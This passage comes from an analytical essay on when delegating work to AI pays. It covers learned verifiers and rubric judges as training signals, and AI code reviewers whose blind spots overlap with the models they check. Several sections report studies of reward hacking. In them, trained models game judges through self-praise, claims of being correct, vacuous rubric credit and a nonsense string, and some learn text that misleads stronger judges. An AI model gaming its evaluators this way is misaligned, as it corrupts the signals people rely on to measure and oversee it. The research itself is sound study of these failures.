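For field A this is 83%, so delegation pays immediately. For field B it is 17%. If failures halve every $T$ months, the wait is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{0.4}{1 - (a+v)/W}$$

which gives about 10 months for field B. The next table shows how the wait depends on checking time and learning speed.

| Checking time | Required failure rate | Wait if failures halve every 8 months | Wait if failures halve every 4 months |
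|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Below 83% | None | None |
| 35 minutes | Below 33% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 45 minutes | Below 17% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 50 minutes | Below 8% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 54 minutes | Below 1.7% | 37 months | 18 months |
| 55 minutes or more | None is low enough | Never pays | Never pays |

The data loop could lengthen field B's wait because field B produces hardly any feedback until people start delegating, while field A produces it from the first day. If field B's failures halve only every 12 months without that feedback, the wait grows from 10 months to 15. The research loop could shorten the wait. If it doubles the speed of learning in both fields, field B's wait falls from 10 months to five.

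As with the hour-long bug fix, once a check takes 55 minutes, no model is good enough to make checked delegation worthwhile. Checked delegation will therefore lag permanently only if checking continues to take nearly as long as doing the work. People may also stop checking. If a missed error wastes five hours, unchecked delegation in field B becomes better than working by hand after nine months, a month before checked delegation does.

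Field A still benefits more than field B once both have started delegating. With a perfect model, a task takes 10 minutes of a person's time in field A and 50 in field B, so work becomes six times as fast in field A but only 1.2 times as fast in field B. Delegation in field B would start eight months earlier if its check were 10 minutes shorter, and five months earlier if learning were twice as fast.

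## Learned verifiers as a training signal for judgment

If AI improves slowly in field B because developers have no automatic checker for it, a learned verifier could speed up progress. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, and the update works the same way whether the score comes from a test suite or a model. It is harder to ensure that the score still tracks quality after hundreds of training steps have pushed it up.

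### What the judge receives and returns

Researchers usually call the scoring model a judge. There are six common ways to use one:

| Method | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The question, the attempt and a good answer from an expert or a stronger model | A rating, such as 1 to 10 |
| Rubric | The question, the attempt and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion, or one overall rating |
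| Generative reward model | The question and the attempt | Written reasoning, then a score |
| Pairwise preference | The question and two attempts | The better attempt |
| Panel | The same material, sent to several models | Several verdicts, which a rule combines |
| Self-scoring | The model's own attempt | Its own criticism and score |

Developers can combine these methods, for example by having a panel apply a rubric. The methods also differ in how many judgments they require. Scoring 16 attempts one by one takes 16 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 120.

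A reference answer works best when good answers resemble one another. If the reference memo recommends entering Brazil, a judge may mark down an equally good memo that recommends staying out. A rubric avoids this by listing what any good memo should contain.

### A rubric for the memo about Brazil

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. In one version of their method, the reward is the weighted share of items that the attempt satisfies:

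$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides the attempt satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for one about avoiding a pitfall. RLVR is the special case with a single item that a program can check.

The next table applies these weights to a short invented rubric. Memo A is honest but incomplete. Memo B covers everything, but its market size figure is made up.

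| Item | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Considers a fall in the exchange rate | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Compares a local partner with a new subsidiary | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a timetable | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unsupported figures | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 | 3.0/3.9 = 0.77 |

Memo B gets the higher score, although a director would be right to throw it away. If these were the only two attempts in the group, GRPO would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, the same as if B had scored 1 and A had scored 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small mistake in the rubric can cause a large update in the wrong direction.

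A five-item rubric allows more possible scores than pass/fail grading, so fewer groups end in a tie that leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

### Gains on medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The table shows results on 1,000 conversations held out from training. In the rubric versions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating. This worked better overall than adding up the weights of individual criteria.

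| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the attempt directly | 23.9% |
| Judge compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Training a model against a learned verifier, even the crudest one, worked better than training it to imitate examples. Expert knowledge also helped, since a model that saw reference answers wrote better rubrics than one that didn't, and its rubrics were about as good as those written by people.

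However, physicians didn't read the answers. In the paper's main comparisons, GPT-4o-mini graded the model both during training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from fitting GPT-4o-mini's grading habits. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is less vulnerable to this problem because it has an answer key. On it, a model trained on science rubrics did 7% better in relative terms than one trained on direct ratings, compared with up to 31% better on HealthBench.

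*Autorubric* (2026) used the method to train a model to follow complicated instructions, with about seven expert-written criteria per request. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter, so rubric training doesn't always reward padding. The test covered only 81 requests, which were also used to choose which version of the model to keep, so the true gain may be smaller.

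Rubrics can also help where an automatic checker exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses them to penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which an answer key does not detect when the final number is right.

### A verifier for proofs in prose

The best evidence that a learned verifier can replace a missing checker comes from mathematics. In January 2025 DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it could not reliably score them. By November it had trained a model to do the scoring. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the process:

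1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score $s$. If it predicted $s'$, it earned $1 - |s' - s|$.
3. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its verdict.
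4. They trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's score as its reward.

The average quality score of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 once the meta-verifier contributed to the reward, but the meta-verifier also produced those scores.

The proof writer also had to score itself. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate self-assessment. If the written criticism is sound, the rewards are:

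| The proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore pays better than bluffing, and fixing the flaw pays best.

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data to catch them. Shao and colleagues produced this data by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critical reports, and a score of 1 if no run found a genuine fault. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

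Running a verifier repeatedly helps if the runs make different mistakes. If each run has an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 64 runs will detect it 96% of the time. But more runs won't help if the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw at all.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, which makes the result much stronger than a gain measured only by models. However, they were grading their own project's model, and the paper doesn't describe the grading as blind. The results also depended on a very large search, so they don't show how much of the improvement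 came from training.

In this case, the lack of an automatic checker held DeepSeek back for less than a year, which is evidence against the fourth premise. But proofs are easier to judge than most work that no simple program can score. Mathematicians nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof works, everything they need is on the page, and once someone points out a gap, others can confirm it. The directors reading the memo about Brazil have none of these advantages.

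### Scores that rise while answers get worse

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J = q + B + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Training raises $J$ by whichever route is easier. Early on, that is often better answers. Once those become hard to find, raising $B$ may be easier, and $q$ can fall while $J$ keeps rising. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues had shown this in 2023 for learned reward models, using a separate reward model as the measure of true quality.

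Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured it for rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to use for every training attempt.

On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then started to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

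Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stricter grader, a fixed difference in strictness would lower its whole curve and couldn't make the curve bend while the other one rose. Its grading errors might have changed as the answers changed, but Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the trained model's answers had become more uniform and template-like.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined which mistakes the training exploited. They compared two training judges with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At each checkpoint, they took the rubric items for which the model being trained had newly received credit and counted how many were rejected by all three panel models.

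| | Weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

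Even if a judge agrees with the panel five times in six before training, that is weak evidence of how accurately it will grade once the model has found the kinds of answer it grades incorrectly. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit the weaker judge gave was undeserved by the panel's standard.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, judges gave full credit for meeting half of a requirement, as when a memo discusses a local partner but never mentions a subsidiary. In the second, they credited a point that the answer only implied. In the third, they accepted a related point in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls credit for absent content "vacuous credit". The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions.

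### Good grading of an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare a medical model trained under the stronger judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

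Training made the answers more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 points, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain these declines, since 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or other things it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that belong in a medical answer, but not every way the answer could mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

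This result weakens the case for *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose main medical test also used a rubric. It doesn't show that the earlier models got worse overall, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained different models on different rubrics. Models also did the judging on both sides of the comparison. The panel members agreed with human experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agree with each other, but that test doesn't show whether physicians would share the panel's overall preferences.

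### Praise, style and nonsense

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with the content. A real judge has many such biases at once, so Wang and colleagues planted them one at a time. They used a judge with no added bias and gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical questions:

| Training | HealthBench score |
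|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge with no added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases that bless the reader | 43.2 |
| Bonus for answers that praise themselves | 36.1 |

Rewarding self-praise left the model worse than no training. The size of the bonus was artificial, so the table shows the effect a strong bias can have but doesn't measure how much harm real biases cause.

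In six of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally did so sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature the judge favoured, probably because training rewarded the feature and the quality of the answer together. If good memos often open with a summary, for example, the model will soon exploit a judge that overrates summaries, and a developer watching the first hundred steps will see nothing wrong because the memos are also improving.

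*OPD Before RL* (2026) found something similar without planting a bias. Some answers earned high rubric scores by claiming to be correct. When a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each rubric item, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described a training run in which a model acted as the judge and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and that it happened to rate as certainly correct. A developer can train the judge to reject that string, but Karpathy said the new judge will have other weaknesses of the same kind. KataGo's developer had the same problem with attacks on the Go program.

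Karpathy concluded that training against a model judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. Later experiments suggest this is too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues' medical model improved for about 240 steps, as scored by the stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 under the weaker judge and were still rising at the end under the stronger one.

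### Stronger judges and stronger models

A model that improves will eventually make mistakes its judge can't detect. The judge might keep up if it reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then used those judges to train other models.

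When the judges scored without reasoning, the scores they gave again rose while the large model's fell. Training with judges that reasoned first produced models that the large model rated very highly. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters worked better than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion. Even with rubrics written by the large model, the non-reasoning judges did not match the reasoning ones.

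When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the highly rated models had learned to write text that misled the large model. Such text also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark, so it would have looked like an excellent writer to anyone who saw only the benchmark.

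So a model can learn to exploit a judge much larger than itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the weaker judge, the share of undeserved credit grew by about 25 percentage points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Within that range, the judge's quality mattered far more than the trained model's size. None of these models is close in ability to the leading ones of late 2026, which could find subtler weaknesses in a judge but could also serve as better judges.

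Liu and colleagues' work also casts doubt on the usual practice of choosing a judge by how well it scores a fixed set of answers. After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges did almost equally well on this measure, but they had very different effects when other models trained against them. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which compares pairs of answers using criteria written for each comparison, reports 90.7 on one such fixed test, against 84.1 for the best openly available reward model. That is a clear improvement on fixed answers, but a model in training keeps changing its answers in response to the judge.

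Reasoning judges aren't cheap, either. Liu and colleagues needed as much hardware to run the judge as to train the model.

### What the remedies achieve

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's items at each step, so that no single item contributes to the reward every time. All attempts in a group are scored on the same items, which keeps the comparison fair. Similar items can undermine dropout, because if three items check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A second version therefore groups similar items and removes them together.

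*ConRub-Med* (2026) subtracts credit for wrong content instead of treating it as an omission. If memo B in the Brazil example lost the item's full weight for its invented market figure instead of earning it, B's reward would fall from 0.77 to 1.0/3.9 = 0.26, well below A's. In *ConRub-Med*, training scores were lower than with yes-or-no grading, but the answers were shorter and did better on medical tests.

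| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing about half the items, medicine | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, steps 400 to 600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Removing about half the items, science | The same | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Stronger training judge, medicine | Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, rated without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Stronger training judge, science | The same | −1.65 | −0.31 |
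| Negative credit for wrong content | Average medical score | 49.26 | 51.51 |

These remedies slow the decline but don't prevent it. With half the items removed, the science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Stopping the medical run at step 240 would have given a score of 31.2%, better than the later average with dropout.

The training judge's score can't show when to stop training because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely the model is to produce those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. When it stops narrowing, training has probably stopped helping. In their four runs, this point came within 100 steps of the peak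 in the panel's score.

Stopping early protects quality but gives up any further improvement. A model training on unit tests can continue much longer if the tests are good. A rubric also stops providing a training signal on a prompt when every attempt earns full marks. In one model that *OPD Before RL* examined after 600 steps, all eight attempts did so on 41.2% of prompts. People then have to write harder criteria, just as they have to find harder bugs for training on unit tests.

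### Whether judgment can be made verifiable

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy called the reward models of the time "just a vibe check", because they predicted what people would like rather than whether a problem had been solved. In 2026 he said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and that even for writing a council of model judges could give reasonable results. The two statements are compatible if "to some extent" is a major qualification. A model judge can improve an essay for a few hundred steps without being a reliable measure of good writing.

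Sceptics' first objection is that a learned verifier inherits the limits of whoever taught it. The experiments partly support this. Rubrics were better when the people writing them had seen expert answers, and Liu and colleagues' judges needed access to the large model's reasoning, including its blind spots. But DeepSeek's proof-writing model beat every human contestant on the Putnam after learning from mathematicians' grades. People can recognize a better proof than they could have written, and a verifier trained on their grades can pass that ability on. It can't easily correct their idea of a good answer, though. If experienced consultants all overrate confident forecasts, a judge trained on their marks will too, and training against that judge will produce memos full of confident forecasts.

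The other objection is that some results can be seen only in the real world. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the investor Wing VC, quotes Dario Amodei, who named planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel as tasks that are hard to verify. Readers can judge a novel as soon as they finish it, though they will disagree, while a plan for Mars may look perfect until the landing. For tasks that depend on real-world results, Wing VC describes companies that run physical experiments and use the results as rewards. An experiment can test a new material directly, but each attempt takes laboratory time and money.

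For the memo about Brazil, a rubric can reward signs of competent advice, such as sourced figures and a plan for a weaker currency. Training with this rubric should improve the memos, but a company could only learn whether high-scoring advice works by following up on real decisions.

Testing the judge would require far fewer decisions than training does. Suppose companies succeed 60% of the time when they follow memos that the judge rates highly and 50% of the time when they follow the rest, a small gap because luck matters so much. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 385 decisions of each kind, compared with the 5.3 million verdicts in R1-Zero's training. The judge could then score millions of practice memos at little cost. But once a model has trained against the judge, its memos are no longer like the ones in the test. To find out whether the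 scores still predict success, the company would have to follow up on several hundred new decisions and wait another three years.

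## AI reviewers in place of human checkers

A learned verifier may improve the model that writes a memo or a bug fix, but whoever receives the work still has to decide whether to accept it. An AI reviewer could make that decision easier and lead people to delegate sooner, even in fields where checking by hand is slow.

A typical review has four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the work along with its context, such as the original request and the rest of the software project.
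2. It gathers evidence by running tests or looking up sources.
3. It lists the problems it finds, usually with the most serious first.
4. A person examines whatever the reviewer flagged, and perhaps a sample of what it passed.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product in which several agents search a code change for bugs in parallel and then recheck the suspected bugs to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

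OpenAI's reviewer deliberately lets some bugs through to avoid false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to save more than it costs:

$$P\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P)\,C_{\text{false}} > 0$$

Here $P$ is the chance that the comment is right. If a correct comment saves an hour, every comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes, then a comment is worth making only if $P$ is above 21%.

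A learned verifier used in training can be far more sensitive than an AI reviewer, since nobody has to read its false alarms. It can also use information about the task that isn't available when a user submits work. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate tools, so a developer with a good learned verifier may still lack a good AI reviewer.

### Why shared errors matter more than average accuracy

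Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 20 are wrong. One reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Another shares the agent's blind spots, so it catches only half of the wrong outputs.

| | Catches 80% of errors | Shares blind spots, catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Good outputs flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Outputs a person checks | 24 | 18 |
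| Outputs passed | 76 | 82 |
| Errors among those passed | 4 (5.3%) | 10 (12.2%) |
| Correct verdicts overall | 88% | 82% |

Shared blind spots lower the reviewer's overall accuracy by only six points, because it judges the 80 good outputs equally well in both cases. But they more than double the error rate among the outputs that no human checks.

The difference also affects whether a company saves money overall by using an AI reviewer. Suppose an AI review costs $3 and a person's check costs $50 and finds every error. Checking all 100 outputs by hand costs $5,000. With the first reviewer, the company spends $1,500 in total and misses four errors, so it saves money if a missed error costs less than $875 on average. With the second, it spends $1,200 but misses ten errors, so it saves money only if a missed error costs less than $380 on average.

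A manager who saw only the bills and the number of flags would prefer the second reviewer. Someone has to check outputs that the reviewer passed to discover the problem. Telling a 12.2% error rate from a 5.3% one takes about 110 such checks by the usual statistical standards, which is more than the number of outputs in the whole batch.

A company can also plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past its new reviewers, as Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The method works for documents too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research papers, for example by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results. However, somebody has to think of each planted error, so these errors may not resemble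 the ones that both the writer and the reviewer overlook.

A second reviewer that independently catches 80% of errors would reduce the four missed errors to 0.8 on average, but one that misses the same errors as the first would leave all four. Even a weaker reviewer that independently catches half would leave only two on average. Adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms, since two independent reviewers that each flag 10% of good outputs would together flag about 15 of the 80.

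### How many bugs reviewers find

Companies that sell AI reviewers have published figures from their own use. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. At Anthropic, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, though they can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed.

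AI reviewers can be tested on the changes behind past failures. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that Datadog, a software monitoring company, ran Codex on old changes that had contributed to incidents. Engineers judged that its comments would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. The Datadog changes had all passed review before, so catching even a fifth of them is a real gain. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, and the test didn't count false alarms on harmless changes.

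Whether an AI reviewer catches a bug can depend on the model and the context it is given. A bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning got past several human and automated reviews, along with the tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

External benchmarks directly measure how many bugs AI reviewers miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, then asked agents to review the changes that contained them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people discovered the other half later. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second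 in its top five comments. A review cost about $3.

Overall, that agent found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. The benchmark was built so that human reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs. The agent found 64.2% of the ones they missed, which brings the combined total to 82.1%.

These results are close to the 80% in the first column of the screening example, but they depend on somebody reading five comments per change. The agent's first comment identified the bug only 42% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where recognizing a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

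Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest agents found about a third of known defects. Several commercial and open-source tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). These results don't contradict Yang and colleagues', because the models and scoring differ. Pereira and colleagues also used bugs that had already reached finished software, and Claude Opus 4.6 found only 36% of such bugs in Yang and colleagues' test.

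Agents in that test opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in 56.2%. When they missed it, they had usually opened the right file but misunderstood the code. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the author's description. Models from different developers can therefore make the same mistake by relying on the same misleading text.

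### Same model or different model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Authors revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. This could be because the model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, or because bugs in AI-written code are harder to find.

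Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, notes that on one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

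Song tested how much a second model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewed the altered work without seeing the original requests.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (43%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (43%) |
| One by each | 85 (57%) |

If the two models had missed errors independently, one review by each would have found about 96, so their blind spots partly overlapped. Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song used a program to match comments to errors and didn't check its matches by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

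Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. Combining three reviews by one OpenAI model raised the share of bugs found by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for combining reviews by three different models. Asking the single model for a more comprehensive list of findings raised the share by 5.3 points, at a similar cost to one ordinary review.

A reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models solve 116 programming problems and then had a reviewer either keep or rewrite each solution without running it:

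| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failed solutions and broke 13 that worked. A reviewer that only comments does less damage, because somebody can reject a bad suggestion. For these problems, a user with access to both models would have done best to use Claude's solutions without the review.

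Models may also rate their own work too favorably, which is a separate problem from lacking the knowledge to recognize an error. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software fixes and rate them. When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, 99% of the time it ranked a fix that passed its tests above one that failed. When it rated them in the conversation where it had written them, the figure fell to 89–92%. In Song's experiment, starting a new conversation made little difference.

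Other evidence suggests that favouritism is limited. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that a Claude model seemed to prefer its own code largely because it preferred code with documentation, which it also did when judging other models' code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little sign that models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program has confirmed the corrections. Using a new conversation for the review is still a sensible precaution, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

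### Whether people end up with less to check

Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Changes written by people got through review faster, but those submitted by automated accounts took longer. Submissions rose sharply at first. Later, people submitted fewer changes, while automated accounts kept submitting more than before. Maintainers therefore ended up with a heavier workload.

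In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than other developers. The tools may still have helped, because the most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to adopt them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews helped experts find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

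AI reviewers can support a warning much more easily than an approval. Anthropic requires its agents to prove that each finding is valid, and a person can quickly confirm a bug by running a test that makes the program fail, but no single test can show that a change has no bugs. AI review therefore makes flagged work easier to handle, but most of the potential saving in human effort comes from outputs that nobody reads.

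### Peer review, forecasts and citations

Academic peer review shows how much faster AI can assess work that has no automatic check. Xu and colleagues report that a 2026 AI conference with more than 23,000 submissions produced AI reviews within a day. They also cite research showing that AI reviewers gave more uniform evaluations than people did and that superficial rewriting could manipulate the AI reviewers' scores. Uniformity is a disadvantage if the purpose of having several reviewers is to get different opinions.

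*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three AI agents score research papers that the same agents had written. Differences in how strict the agents were affected the scores more than any bias towards their own papers. Claude Code gave its own papers an average score of 4.6, while Kimi Code gave them 6.2. Kimi Code was lenient towards all three agents' papers, and it gave its own a lower average score than it gave either of the others'. If an editor used a fixed cut-off score, the decision on many papers would depend on which agent reviewed them.

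Agreement among models is also weak evidence about the future. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ equally accurate forecasts have error correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

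Averaging three forecasts reduces the error by only 8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32% when the correlation is 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. If three models all endorse the Brazil memo's exchange-rate forecast, the directors learn little more than they would from one.

Looking up outside evidence can break this dependence. A reviewer that searches court records for every case cited in a legal brief can catch an invented one, even if the same model invented it, because the answer comes from the records and not the model's memory. Deciding whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument still takes legal judgment, so the blind spots still matter there.

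Song's small test on 12 news articles suggests that a second model can help find errors in fields other than software. Three fact-checking reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, and adding three by Claude raised the share to 86.0%, though three more by GPT-5.4 might also have raised it.

### Formal proof as a check at the point of use

A proof checker doesn't share the writer's blind spots, because it doesn't judge whether an argument looks plausible. Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel, which should accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote them. Readers have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but not the author.

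The recipient still has to check the theorem's statement, but that can mean reading a page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument. Suppose a bank asks for proof that its payment software never lets a balance fall below zero. Software that refuses every payment would pass, like the sorting function that always returns an empty list, so the bank also has to require that valid payments go through. It should also check whether the proof rests on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

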